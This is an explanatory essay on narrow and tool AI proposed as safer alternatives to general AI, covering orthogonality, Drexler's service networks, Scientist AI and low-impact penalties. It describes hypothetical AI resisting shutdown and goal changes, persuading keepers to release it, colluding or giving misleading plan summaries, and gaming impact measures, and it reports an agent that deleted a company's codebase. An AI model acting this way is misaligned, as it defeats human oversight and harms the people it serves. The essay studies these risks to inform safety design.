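# Narrow AI built to reduce catastrophic risk, as an alternative to general AI

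## What narrow AI means, and how a single goal differs from a limited ability

Narrow AI is artificial intelligence that does one task, or a few closely related ones, such as playing chess or ranking search results. General AI can do or learn most intellectual tasks, including ones nobody built it for. Much of the worry about an AI catastrophe concerns general AI, so some people propose building narrow systems that protect people instead of building general AI. In the simplest version of this proposal, an AI built only to stop asteroids, or only to stop other AIs that have escaped human control, can be extremely good at that job while posing no danger elsewhere.

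The hope that AI might protect humanity predates this proposal and began with a much more powerful kind of machine. The philosopher Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills. He thought such a machine could reduce or remove other existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, and he concluded that people should build it with great care and as soon as possible. Advocates of narrow systems hope AI can protect humanity without being superintelligent. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, want to speed up particular AI applications that help with existential risks, including some aimed at a single risk. The essay *Satisf-AI* goes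 further and suggests that narrowly focused systems could supply much of what people want from a superintelligence, which would weaken the competitive pressure to build one.

### Four limits that share one word

"Narrow" can describe an AI's goal or its ability. An AI that pursues one goal, such as a chess engine that aims only to win, is a single-goal system, however broad its abilities. An AI that can solve problems in only one domain is better called a "specialised system", because that name leaves its goal open. Familiar software usually has both limits, so they are easy to confuse.

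People also call a system narrow when it can affect the world in only limited ways. An AI might be able to print text, move a robot arm or run code, and engineers can restrict these actions from outside the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls restrictions on a system's direct effects on the world, such as limits on its internet access, "sandboxing". Autonomy is a separate property, the extent to which the system proceeds without a person deciding the next step. An AI that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal is an agent, whereas tool AI gives people answers or plans and leaves the acting to them.

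The table below sorts four systems by these limits. Three of them exist, and the fourth, the paperclip maximiser, is an imagined superintelligence that turns everything, including people, into paperclips because that is its only goal.

| System | Goal | Ability | Actions | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | One: win the game | One game | Legal moves | Picks its own moves within a game |
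| Protein-structure predictor | One: predict molecular shapes accurately | One scientific domain | Outputs a predicted structure | None: people decide what to do with the output |
| Chatbot | No single task: responds to varied requests | Broad | Text, unless developers add more | Low: waits for the next request |
| Paperclip maximiser | One: make paperclips | Broader than any human's | Anything physically possible | Complete |

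The chatbot's row is the easiest to change. With software that lets it browse and run code, the same language model can work through a long project with little supervision; Bengio and colleagues list Claude Code and ChatGPT Agent among general-purpose AI agents. A developer can therefore broaden the chatbot's entries in the last two columns without training a new model. Ability is harder to broaden this way, since a chess engine with an internet connection can still only play chess.

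A system that is permitted only a few kinds of action may still have broad abilities. *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book on AI risk, discusses an idea once floated by senior figures in AI. They suggested using a powerful AI only to talk, and having it persuade politicians to ban dangerous AI development. To persuade people who are on their guard, the system would have to predict many possible reactions and steer between them. This takes a detailed understanding of people and of the world they talk about, even though talking sounds harmless compared with controlling robots or a biology laboratory. Chatbots had to be general in a way that chess engines did not. The argument is strongest when the permitted output is open conversation. It is much weaker for a system that may only print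 the predicted orbits of asteroids, since doing that well doesn't require understanding politicians.

The official definitions can be confusing. Bengio and colleagues define narrow AI as a model or system designed for "only one specific task or a few very similar tasks", and general-purpose AI as one that can perform a variety of tasks. They count AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt such models to different jobs. A model trained on protein structure also helps to predict how proteins interact, find where small molecules bind, and design small ring-shaped protein fragments called cyclic peptides. These jobs are all in biochemistry, and AlphaFold 3 cannot do unrelated tasks. By the same reasoning, a planetary defence system that found asteroids, computed their orbits and designed deflection missions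 might count as general-purpose, though it would still be specialised in the sense that matters to the proposal. General-purpose AI is also different from artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a term Bengio and colleagues reserve for a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people at all or almost all cognitive tasks.

### Why a narrow goal gives no safety by itself

In Bostrom's paperclip maximiser scenario, a well-meaning team mistakenly gives a superintelligence the wrong goal, and it starts converting first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), an overview by a charity evaluator, describes a companion scenario of Bostrom's. Someone asks an AI to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed, and it turns the Solar System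 into computing hardware, including the atoms of the people who wanted the answer. Both goals are very narrow. The harm comes from the AI's broad abilities, which a developer does not reduce by limiting only its goal.

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that even a very intelligent machine would not necessarily decide that paperclips aren't worth making. According to his orthogonality thesis, an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which is as useful for one goal as for another. If an AI's sole aim were to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, greater intelligence would make it better at counting but would not necessarily change its aim.

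Bostrom claims only that such a machine is possible, not that anyone will build one. He allows exceptions, such as a mind too simple to hold a complicated goal. But he thinks it would be easier to give an AI a simple goal like this than a human-like set of values. This raises a concern about the proposal, because "stop asteroids" appeals to people partly for its simplicity.

Orthogonality alone is compatible with a harmless superintelligence that only counts sand. The reason to expect harm is instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different final goals give a capable agent many of the same sub-goals. Bostrom gives the example of an AI whose final goal is to calculate the digits of pi. It will calculate more digits if it keeps running and keeps the same goal, so it has reason to avoid shutdown and to prevent anyone from editing that goal. More computers would also let it calculate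 more digits, and pi has infinitely many, so it has reason to go on acquiring resources. It could also have reason to harm people, even without hostility toward them, because they might interfere and their bodies contain matter it could use. The Future of Life Institute's *Friendly AI* (2017) likewise attributes the risk to competence rather than malice.

Put "prevent asteroid impacts" in place of the digits, and most of the steps still go through. An AI with that one goal, and with the ability to reason about everything that bears on it, would have a reason to secure rockets, factories and energy, and to stop operators who might someday assign it other work. Its goal concerns rocks hitting the Earth and makes no mention of the people living there. (A goal with a stopping point, such as ten paperclips, is a different case.)

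How far an agent would act on such reasons depends on its situation, and the thesis has more conditions than its popular versions suggest. Bostrom mainly has in mind a superintelligence with no serious rivals. An agent that lacks the technology to turn raw matter easily into something useful may find that more resources are not worth the effort, and one that faces competitors of similar power must weigh other considerations. The agent must also be intelligent enough to recognise the sub-goals, so the argument may not apply to an agent with limited ability.

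A chess engine has both a single goal and a limited ability. Its goal is to win, and the Future of Life Institute recommends playing one to anybody who wants to experience a machine's goal prevailing over their own. But the engine represents only a chessboard, so it cannot work out that somebody could unplug the computer, or prevent them from doing so. In 2003 Bostrom wrote that Deep Blue, the IBM machine that had beaten the world champion in 1997, was not vastly superior to the best humans even at chess. Engines have since become far better than human players, but this has not made them any better at persuasion or computer hacking.

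GiveWell made a similar point in 2015, as one of several reasons for uncertainty about the risk. To lose control of an AI, people would seemingly have to build one that considers a wide range of actions and reasons across many domains. A narrower system might read scientific papers and propose experiments without any skill in strategic planning, social influence or cybersecurity. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) draws the same distinction, defining narrow intelligence as the ability to solve one given hard problem and general intelligence as the ability to solve any solvable one. It attributes the existential threat to something smarter than people in every domain and indifferent to what they care about. If the proposal succeeds, then, it will probably be mainly because the AI's abilities are limited.

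Cohen and colleagues tried to keep the agent's ability general and rely on other limits for safety. They describe an agent that learns from rewards and runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, where it can only print text to a screen. It works in episodes and chooses actions only to maximise reward in the current one. The episode ends when the operator opens the door to leave, and by then the agent has received all of that episode's rewards. Influence over the outside world therefore can't increase the reward it is maximising, which removes the usual reason to seek power. Bostrom had warned that a superintelligence on an isolated computer might talk its keepers into releasing it. The sealed-room design differs from ordinary confinement because it is meant to leave the agent with nothing to gain from release. Cohen and colleagues prove that, given enough time, the agent would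 collect reward at least as well as a human mentor. But the result is only theoretical, because the algorithm would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it, which no computer can do. The safety argument also holds only in the long run and under assumptions about how the agent models its surroundings.

A specialised system can still surprise its makers inside its domain. The machine learning researcher Krakovna (2015) describes an example in *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion*. In one experiment, a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by trial and selection, had to design an oscillator on a configurable circuit board. It designed a makeshift radio that produced the required oscillation by picking up a signal from nearby computers. This was harmless, but a system that steers asteroids could be dangerous if it met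 the letter of its task in a way its makers didn't intend.

The danger of a narrow system also depends on who uses it. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* accepts that loss of control depends on general AI, but points out that a malicious expert could develop a new biological weapon with a model that is strong in biology alone. Even if a specialised system never seeks power itself, that doesn't guarantee it poses no danger elsewhere.

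### Asteroids and paperclips

The simple version of the proposal groups asteroids with runaway AIs. Both can be existential risks, but a protective system would have to meet very different demands for each. An asteroid is a natural hazard that moves according to physical laws astronomers know well, and it does not react to a plan to deflect it. A mistake could still be fatal, but engineers can look for mistakes beforehand by testing the system against known physics, and the system needs no knowledge of anything outside the problem.

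A paperclip maximiser would be an opponent that adapts to whatever people try against it. Bostrom wrote that it would resist "with all its might" any attempt to alter its goal, because it could see that a version of itself with another goal would make fewer paperclips. He also argues that outsiders can predict the sub-goals of a superintelligence, such as gathering resources, but not the particular steps it would take, which might be clever and counterintuitive and might even exploit undiscovered physics. Defenders therefore couldn't list its moves in advance, and a defensive AI trained only on known attacks would be exposed as soon as the opponent tried something else. For example, a system that understands only computers would miss a switch from breaking into computers to bribing or persuading people, and each skill its designers add to close such a gap makes it less specialised.

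## The case for specialised systems in place of general ones

People who favour limited AI differ on what to limit. Some would keep an AI's abilities broad but take away its power to act. Others would divide the work among many systems and give each one a bounded job. They all believe that people could get most of what they want from a superintelligence without building an agent with broad abilities and open-ended goals.

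### Tools that leave the acting to people

GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky coined the term "tool AI" in a critique of the Singularity Institute, according to the forum LessWrong. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012) reproduces this part of the critique. The institute hoped to build powerful agents with safe goals, and Karnofsky thought it had overlooked tool AI as a less dangerous option. His example was Google Maps, which scores routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The user can follow the route, change the settings or ignore it. The program is much better than Karnofsky at planning routes, but it has no reason to trick him into taking one.

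Karnofsky compared the instructions for an agent with those for a tool. Both begin by calculating which action would most increase some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool describes it to users in a form they can understand, along with the likely intermediate results and other actions that score well. Programmers can choose which version to build if they can separate the calculation from the execution, which Karnofsky thought was possible in most or all modern software. For example, the quiz-playing program Watson gave its own answers on the television show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily have displayed its top candidates with a score for each.

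Karnofsky believed that a tool with general ability was possible and would be far safer than an agent with the same ability, so he was not proposing specialised AI. The tool might misunderstand a question and rank a bad plan first, but he saw no reason to expect deliberate deception. Some critics objected that a tool would need to collect data, which is itself a kind of action. He answered that it could work from the data it had and report what else would help. Its operators could let it skip some reviews once experience had shown that this was safe.

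Yudkowsky (2012) gave the institute's reply in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. Karnofsky had sketched a program that goes through every possible action, predicts the outcome, scores it and reports the winner. Yudkowsky pointed out that the sketch didn't explain how the program understands what the user wants, predicts consequences, finds good plans without checking every possibility, or explains those plans to the user. Even a route planner takes shortcuts in its search, and on harder problems most of the difficulty is in the search. Researchers took about 30 years to find a program that could solve any position of a Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves, and they did it by studying the structure of the puzzle and inventing new algorithms. A tool that could outdo them would have to be capable of original computer science, which would make it much more formidable than a route planner.

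Explaining a recommendation is also difficult. If a user asked the chess program Deep Blue why it recommended a move, the full answer would be a tree of billions of possible sequences of moves. A more advanced tool might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and nobody could confirm by reading the sequence that the protein would fold as predicted. Designers might therefore score plans partly on how users react to the explanation, but then a false explanation could score well if it led people to do what the program rated as best.

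Armstrong, in *Tools versus agents*, thought that nearly the whole safety problem with a superintelligent tool lay in how it summarised its plans. Its best plan would probably be a list of ordinary steps, such as funding a certain laboratory, emailing a politician and typing some commands, so people would have to judge the plan by the tool's own summary of where those steps led. If the designers defined a good summary as one that people in the future would agree was good, the summary of a plan that ended by rewiring people's minds until they agreed would meet the definition. The designers couldn't choose a better definition by comparing sample summaries, because they wouldn't know what the underlying plans did.

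These objections are strong against a superintelligence that makes plans for the whole world, but much weaker against a specialised tool. An asteroid planner could output a launch date, a point of impact and the size of the push, and astronomers could enter those numbers into separate software to check whether the asteroid would miss Earth. The protein is an intermediate case, since nobody can understand it by inspection but a laboratory can make and test it. Karnofsky's argument therefore supports specialised tools better than it supports the general one he had in mind.

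A tool's risk also depends on how much it knows about the world. One commenter on Armstrong's post proposed a program that receives axioms and a mathematical statement, returns a proof, and then resets to its initial state. It would know almost nothing about the outside world and so would have little basis for influencing it. Another commenter replied that such a system's usefulness depends on the knowledge people supply. It could solve engineering problems if it were given real physics but no facts about Earth, but it could become very dangerous if it knew enough about humans. Deflecting an asteroid mostly requires physics, so a system built for that task would need little knowledge of humans.

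Yudkowsky also disputed the claim that software naturally takes the form of a tool. Computers reallocate memory without a person's approval, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. Programmers leave people out of these decisions because human advice is too slow or adds too little. People could approve each step of an asteroid mission planned years in advance, but they may not have time to do so during a cyberattack.

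### Many services instead of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed Comprehensive AI Services, a way to get general results from bounded systems. Each service performs a task for someone, such as translating a document or designing a part, and then stops. A service could be superhuman at its task, and the range of tasks covered would keep growing because some services would develop new services.

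Drexler's main example is translation. Knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology improves a translation, and Drexler was happy for the system to have all of it, as long as its task was bounded. More computers or a longer life might help an agent whose goal extends into the future, but they don't help a system whose goal ends with the current sentence. If developers train the system for both quality and efficiency, the training will tend to remove any planning that doesn't contribute to the translation. Drexler also used Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to support his view. If almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, then a highly intelligent system can have a small goal with a clear end.

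A service of this kind performs a specialised task but may need broader knowledge to do it. A system that understood politics well enough to translate a tense negotiation would have some of the knowledge needed to manipulate people. The safety argument depends on training the system to use this knowledge only for translation. Drexler noted that translation software at the time behaved this way, but he considered it an open question how many other tasks would follow the same pattern.

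Suppose a client requests something that no existing service can do. One service interprets the request and asks for clarification. Others suggest designs, build and test a new system, monitor it in use and apply the feedback to the next version. Drexler argued that AI could eventually do all of this. He assumed that advances in AI will gradually automate all human tasks, which include the parts of AI research that people still do. AI technology would then speed up its own improvement without any single system having to rewrite itself.

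To explain how a request would reach the right service, Drexler described a space of tasks with many dimensions, in which similar tasks lie close together. Each service covers a region of this space, like a tile on a floor. Software can represent both the request and the services as vectors, which are lists of numbers, and look for services whose vectors point in nearly the same direction as the request. A common measure is cosine similarity:

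cos θ = (q · s) / (|q| |s|)

Here q is the vector for the request and s is the vector for a service. The value is 1 when the two point the same way, and it is usually close to 0 for two random vectors with many dimensions. Drexler cited a 2017 search algorithm that finds 100 near neighbours among more than ten million vectors in milliseconds.

If no tile covers a request, the request passes to a slower system that can train new services across a larger region. If that also fails, even broader research services look for a new design or training method. To the client, the network looks like one system that can do almost anything. Drexler considered such a network general AI already, even though no single agent within it has all the abilities.

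Separating the development of a service from its use can make it faster to train and easier to test. Drexler observed that self-driving cars learn from the pooled experience of the whole fleet, rather than each from its own. N cars gather a given amount of experience in about 1/N of the time that one car would need. The manufacturer trains the software centrally and, because each released version is stable, can test the same system that customers will use before releasing it. Engineers have much less assurance about an agent that keeps modifying itself.

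Bounded tasks are also easier to specify, and mistakes in them usually do less harm. Someone who told a general agent to cure cancer would have to make sure it accounted for everything it must not sacrifice. In Drexler's scheme, one system might run experiments in a particular laboratory while another writes up the results, and neither needs a definition of human welfare. A misleading write-up could still do harm, but other systems and human researchers would have a chance to catch it before a treatment reached patients.

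Drexler's expectations about how developers would achieve breadth have proved less accurate. He thought it implausible that training a single undifferentiated system would be the best way to get both witty conversation and skilful driving. A single language model can now converse, translate and write software, which casts doubt on his general point whether or not it can also drive. Developers do divide large jobs among several AI agents, which somewhat resembles a network of services, but the agents may all be copies of one general model. A network of bounded services might still work, but it is harder to argue that ordinary AI development will produce one by itself.

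A comprehensive network could also build the kind of agent it was meant to replace. Drexler acknowledged this and expected somebody to build such an agent unless others prevented it.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) offers a simpler way to decide which systems to avoid. He describes AGI as combining high levels of autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Aguirre thinks people are so effective because they combine all three, and that AI with the same combination could replace them wholesale.

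A system can be very strong in one or two of autonomy, generality and intelligence without combining all three. AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, is highly intelligent within its field but has little autonomy or generality. A robotic lawn mower has autonomy but little intelligence or generality. A future self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would have both autonomy and intelligence. It could still injure people in a crash, but it would be unlikely to escape human control because it could do nothing except drive.

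Aguirre wants developers to build powerful systems that stay out of the middle region, and he also calls these systems "Tool AI". He uses the term more broadly than Karnofsky, since a system may act by itself if it is weak in generality or intelligence. He thinks people could combine such tools into larger systems and still oversee the whole. The tools would still be disruptive, but he expects their risks to resemble those of other powerful technologies, which societies can govern. He would rely partly on legal limits on computing power to keep developers out of the middle region.

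In 2026, after a meeting in Singapore, more than a hundred contributors from 13 countries used this picture in an agenda for AI safety research. They grouped several methods by the property each reduces. Sandboxing reduces autonomy, and it might have prevented an accident in July 2025, when an AI agent deleted a software company's entire codebase. Machine unlearning reduces generality by suppressing a model's ability in a dangerous field, such as biological weapons. Developers can also limit intelligence to what a job requires, since many everyday requests don't need the strongest model. The contributors warned that the available methods are not always reliable.

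In Aguirre's terms, an asteroid planner can do its job without much generality, while a system built to oppose a paperclip maximiser would probably need all three properties. But his framework mainly helps in assessing the risk of losing control of AI, and is of little use for deliberate misuse.

The three limits also differ in how easily someone could undo them. Developers can add autonomy to a finished system much more easily than they can add new abilities, so limiting generality looks better for lasting safety than limiting autonomy, provided that a system can be very capable in one field without being general.

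### Narrow agents and a system that only explains

Some protective work may require a system that acts. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) lists several limits that developers could place on an agent. They could limit its competence to one field and narrow the scope of its actions to reduce its possible impact on the world. They could also restrict it to short-term planning, which would make complex and dangerous schemes harder to form.

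An agent that steers a deflection spacecraft might therefore have information only about orbits and propulsion, control only that craft's thrusters, and plan only one manoeuvre at a time. A deflection mission can take years, so somebody else would have to make the long-range plan, but astronomers could probably do that with ordinary software. In a conflict, however, an agent that could plan only a few steps ahead might lose to a hostile AI that could plan further.

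The other safeguard is a separate AI that checks what the agent proposes to do. Bengio and colleagues want to build a non-agentic system for this purpose, which they call Scientist AI. It would have two parts. A world model would generate theories to explain the available data, and an inference machine would use them to answer questions, with an explicit measure of uncertainty. Developers would train it to explain what people say and do, instead of training it to imitate them. For each action that an agent proposed, it would estimate the probability of harm,

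P(harm | action, context),

and block the action if this exceeded a limit that people had chosen. The same system could help scientists to form hypotheses and design experiments, and could assist research on how to build smarter AI safely.

Scientist AI would have broad knowledge, so it is not a specialised system. It is closer to Karnofsky's general tool, with added protection against some of the problems his critics described. Armstrong worried that a tool might keep adjusting its list of plans to suit how people would react to the list. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking Scientist AI for predictions about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist, or doesn't affect anything else. An election forecast, for example, would then ignore any influence it might have on voters. Bengio and colleagues would also fix the training objective independently of real-world interactions, to reduce the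 chance that training produces a hidden agent.

Scientist AI's proposers expect more computing power to make it both safer and more accurate, because its training problem has a single best solution and more computing should bring the system closer to it. This argument is theoretical, and nobody had built the system when they made it. Armstrong had also noted that imagined situations create difficulties. If a tool knows that people will never carry out a certain plan, there may be nothing to keep its description of that plan accurate. By mid-2026 the Singapore contributors were still saying that Scientist AI could serve as a guardrail, and they listed such guardrails as a subject for research.

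A non-agentic generalist might also help developers build narrow agents. It could generate training examples for a single field, and the developers could leave out material about persuasion or hacking. The resulting agent would lack many of the skills needed to escape control. The generalist would only answer questions, so neither system would combine broad knowledge with the power to act.

Drexler had made a related suggestion in 2019. Even if developers could reach general intelligence only by building an opaque and risky system, they might use it to produce compact systems that lack the information, skills and goals that make an agent dangerous. He noted that extracting a skill from a trained system can be easier than learning it again from experience. However, a narrow expert might not stay narrow if its work required difficult reasoning, because some of that reasoning might also be useful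 for persuasion or hacking.

### Whether many narrow systems could act as one

Individually harmless systems may be harmful in combination. If one can write software, another can plan and a third can persuade, together they have many of the abilities of the general agent that people were trying to avoid. They could come to behave like an agent without anybody intending it, or cooperate to deceive their users.

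Drexler considered the case for treating a collection of AI services as a single agent very weak. The case often relies on a theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern, which shows that an agent whose choices meet certain consistency conditions must act as if it were maximising the expected value of some numerical score, called a utility function. But Drexler pointed out that a system can meet these conditions trivially, for instance by acting only once. Even when each member of a group maximises its own score, there is no standard way to combine the scores into one for the group, and rational agents can end up with a result that is worse for all of them than another they could have reached. A client can also ask one service to criticise another's work, which would be impossible if they were a single agent.

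Drexler compared a large network of AI services to the world economy. The economy acquires resources and improves technology, but that doesn't mean it has a will or a plan. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because an economy can do great damage without a plan. Drexler saw no sharp line between agents and other systems, and he warned that connected services might develop risky, agent-like behaviour that nobody intended. He was especially concerned that people might deliberately build adaptive systems with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible.

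Drexler was more confident that engineers could guard against deliberate deception. He argued that systems that answer questions can collude more easily when they are few and similar, interact repeatedly, can observe each other's actions, and have a plan that can survive a defector. Engineers can reverse all of these conditions. They can have many different systems propose answers and many others look for faults, so that any one critic might expose a deception. They can also use fixed copies that keep no memory of earlier problems, and give each copy only the information its task requires. Drexler thought engineers would often want to do these things anyway, because doing so improves the answers.

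A simple calculation shows why the number and variety of critics matter. Suppose each of n critics has a probability p of exposing a given deception, and that their judgements are independent. The chance that the deception gets past all of them is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a single critic misses a deception 70 per cent of the time, ten critics that err independently will all miss it less than 3 per cent of the time. But ten copies of one model, given the same information, may all make the same mistake, and then the chance of missing the deception stays close to 70 per cent. This is a serious weakness if developers assemble their "many systems" from copies of a single general model. Critics with separate designs and training data would provide better protection, though they would cost more to build.

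If a guardrail like Scientist AI truly had no goals, it would have no reason to collude with an agent to deceive anyone, however similar the two systems were in other ways. But it could fail to recognise a harmful action. Several agents might each propose a step that looked safe by itself, so the guardrail would have to assess their actions together.

Narrow systems can also cause trouble without colluding or resembling an agent. A self-driving car that is safe among human drivers may be unsafe among other self-driving cars, because those cars don't drive quite like people. Engineers might find such a problem by testing the cars together, but they can't always predict which combinations will fail.

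Drexler's precautions against collusion suit some protective tasks better than others. In asteroid defence, several independent systems could calculate the same orbit from the same observations, and none would need a memory of earlier asteroids or information about the politics of a launch. To be effective, systems defending against a runaway AI would have to keep a record of what it had already tried, share what they had learned and respond together at high speed. Each of these would make it easier for them to collude.

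## The case for a powerful system given one limited task

Some protective jobs may need broader abilities than any specialised system has. For those jobs, people could build a general AI and limit the tasks they give it. This is usually called task-directed AGI, or task-based AGI in *Low impact*, an article on the AI safety website Arbital. Such a system might design a spacecraft one month and a vaccine the next, but each job would have a definite end, and the system would start nothing without an order.

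Bostrom calls this kind of AI a genie. According to *Superintelligence 15*, part of an online reading guide to his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, a genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another, while a sovereign acts autonomously in the world and may pursue long-range objectives.

Supporters think a genie would be easier to make safe than a sovereign. A genie needs only enough power for the task at hand, so its designers can withhold other abilities or stop it from improving itself. It can ask questions before and during the work. Its designers also have less to specify, as with Drexler's bounded services. Some supporters would also keep it largely ignorant of human minds while letting it know a great deal about materials. They hope it could still be strong enough for a pivotal act, an action that durably prevents anyone from destroying the world with AI.

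Bostrom thought the line between a genie and a sovereign was thin, since each could more or less imitate the other. Deflecting a particular asteroid is a task with an end, but an order to keep the Earth safe from asteroids could occupy an AI forever. A genie could describe its plan before acting, but its summary could mislead people just as a tool's could. *Superintelligence 15* points out that an AI with a mistaken idea of what people value wouldn't know which details to mention. A genie also gives a lot of power to whoever commands it.

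### A goal with a stopping point

The simplest way to limit a task is to write the limit into the goal. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible will never have enough, so its designers might ask for exactly ten. *Superintelligence 12*, from the same reading guide, explains why Bostrom thinks this could still end in disaster. Once the AI has apparently made ten paperclips, it can always do slightly better by becoming more certain that there are ten.

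Suppose the AI scores 1 if exactly ten paperclips exist and 0 otherwise. After one count it is 99.9 per cent sure, so its expected score is 0.999. A second count might make it 99.99 per cent sure and add 0.0009, while stopping would add nothing. Later checks add less and less, but the gain never reaches zero, because the AI can't rule out a faulty sensor or a false memory. If it has no other goal and using resources doesn't lower its score, it has a reason to build better instruments, and then more computers to analyse the readings, an outcome Bostrom calls infrastructure profusion.

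The argument fails if checking has a downside for the AI. People stop counting because they have other things to do, and an AI that lost a little of its score with every action would stop once the expected gain from another check was smaller than the loss. A deadline would also help. An AI scored only on how many paperclips exist at noon gains nothing by counting them at one o'clock, although it might still seize resources during the morning to make sure of its score. *Superintelligence 12* suggests that short time horizons and goals that take few resources to achieve should make long-term investment in infrastructure less attractive.

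Designers could also build a satisficer, an agent that accepts a result that is good enough. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong imagines one whose target is an expected total of nine paperclips. It meets this target once it is 90 per cent sure that it has made ten, so it doesn't need to keep recounting them. But if it can rewrite its own program, it could meet its target by turning itself into a maximiser, an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected score. A maximiser will do at least as well as a satisficer in the same position, and becoming one may be easier than working out a detailed plan.

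Several commenters replied that a satisficer has no reason to prefer this route if it can meet its target without changing. Another commenter gave a case where it can't. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and will offer ten if she turns those down. Sally knows she would accept the nine, so her expected total is ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her target. If she first turns herself into a maximiser, she will hold out for the ten, and her expected total rises to ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9.

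The example is contrived, and a designer might be able to prevent this kind of rewriting. But a satisficer could also build a separate maximiser to do its work. Because its target covers only paperclips, the satisficer would have no reason to limit what else the maximiser did along the way or afterwards.

### Penalising side effects

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, tried to limit the AI's effect on everything else. An AI could filter spam by shutting down the internet, or cure a woman's cancer by killing her and destroying every cell in her body. Designers can add exceptions to the goal, but they need more of them as the AI becomes more powerful. Armstrong and Levinstein wanted to give the AI a general reason to leave the world much as it was, so that even a badly chosen goal would do little damage. They wrote its overall score as

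U = u − μR

where u measures success at the task, R measures the AI's impact on the world, and μ sets how much impact matters compared with success. They put an upper limit on u and made a score close to that limit fairly easy to reach. Otherwise the AI might accept a huge penalty in return for an even larger gain.

To measure its impact, the AI needs a baseline. Armstrong and Levinstein chose the world in which the attempt to switch it on fails. To make this a real possibility, they suggested sending the starting signal along a wire that passes through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. X stands for the signal getting through and ¬X for the signal failing. They would also put the AI in a sealed box, so that people outside couldn't tell whether it had started and react to that. The AI should then act so that the world given X looks much like the world given ¬X.

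Taken literally, this is impossible. Every action moves some atoms, and small differences can grow. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that serves apricots instead of biscuits to an undecided voter, who then tips a very close election. They don't think this should count as high impact, because nobody could have predicted it. They therefore compare probabilities of future worlds, and they group together worlds that differ only in unimportant ways, which they call coarse graining. They would describe each world by millions or billions of varied measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. Worlds with the same list of values, V, count as the same. The impact is the largest change in the probability of any such list:

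R = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

For example, suppose there are only two measurements, each either high or low, and that each of the four combinations has a probability of 25 per cent if the AI is off. A quiet plan that changes no probability by more than 0.1 percentage points has R = 0.001. A plan to take control of the stock exchange and keep prices high would raise two of the combinations to 50 per cent, so R = 0.25. If μ is 100, the penalty is 0.1 for the quiet plan and 25 for the takeover. When u can't exceed 1, the AI will choose the quiet plan even if it does the job slightly less well.

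The formula has a weakness when it uses billions of measurements, because each exact combination is then extremely unlikely even without the AI. An AI could push the world towards completely different combinations without changing the probability of any one of them by much. Armstrong and Levinstein allow for softer versions of the measure, and one that added up all the changes would catch this. Their other measures include whether knowing that the AI is on would change the expected value of the future according to any of a large set of utility functions. Another is how much of the future an observer would have to examine to tell that the AI had ever run. A nineteenth-century Londoner who left no trace had a low impact by this last measure.

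Arbital lists ways an AI could keep its measured impact low and still do something terrible. After curing cancer, it might kill enough people to keep annual deaths at the level expected without the cure. It might alter its programmers' minds so that they behave as they would have if it had done nothing. If its actions will disturb the weather anyway, aiming a hurricane at somebody may not add to its measured impact.

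Exempting the good consequences of the task doesn't easily solve this. People who ask an AI to paint every car pink want the owners to be able to notice, but they don't want the paint to contain tiny machines that keep copying themselves. Both are consequences of painting the cars, and the obvious difference is that people would welcome only the first. But if a low-impact AI has to know what people would welcome, it loses much of its advantage over an AI that has learned human values in full. Arbital suggests using the measure more modestly, to pick out the largest effects of a plan so that operators can ask about them.

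### Choosing the strength of the penalty

The designers also have to choose μ. Armstrong and Levinstein thought it was unsafe to start with a value so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it gradually until the AI does something useful. The designers might take a million steps with no result, and the next step might make the AI dangerous without it ever having been useful.

An invented example shows how this could happen. The AI in it can do nothing (u = 0, R = 0), follow a modest plan (u = 0.9) or follow a drastic one (u = 1, R = 0.4). If the modest plan has R = 0.01, the AI chooses it when μ is between about 0.26 and 90, does nothing above that range and chooses the drastic plan below it. The designers therefore have plenty of room to set μ so that the AI chooses the modest plan. But if the modest plan has R = 0.38, the AI does nothing when μ is above 2.5 and chooses the drastic plan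 below that, so no value of μ makes it choose the modest plan.

Armstrong and Levinstein thought modest plans might have a high impact. News that a powerful AI had done anything could spread and affect economic policy, philosophy and the future of AI development. If the AI can predict this, it may have no low-impact way to be useful, and every setting will make it do either nothing or a great deal.

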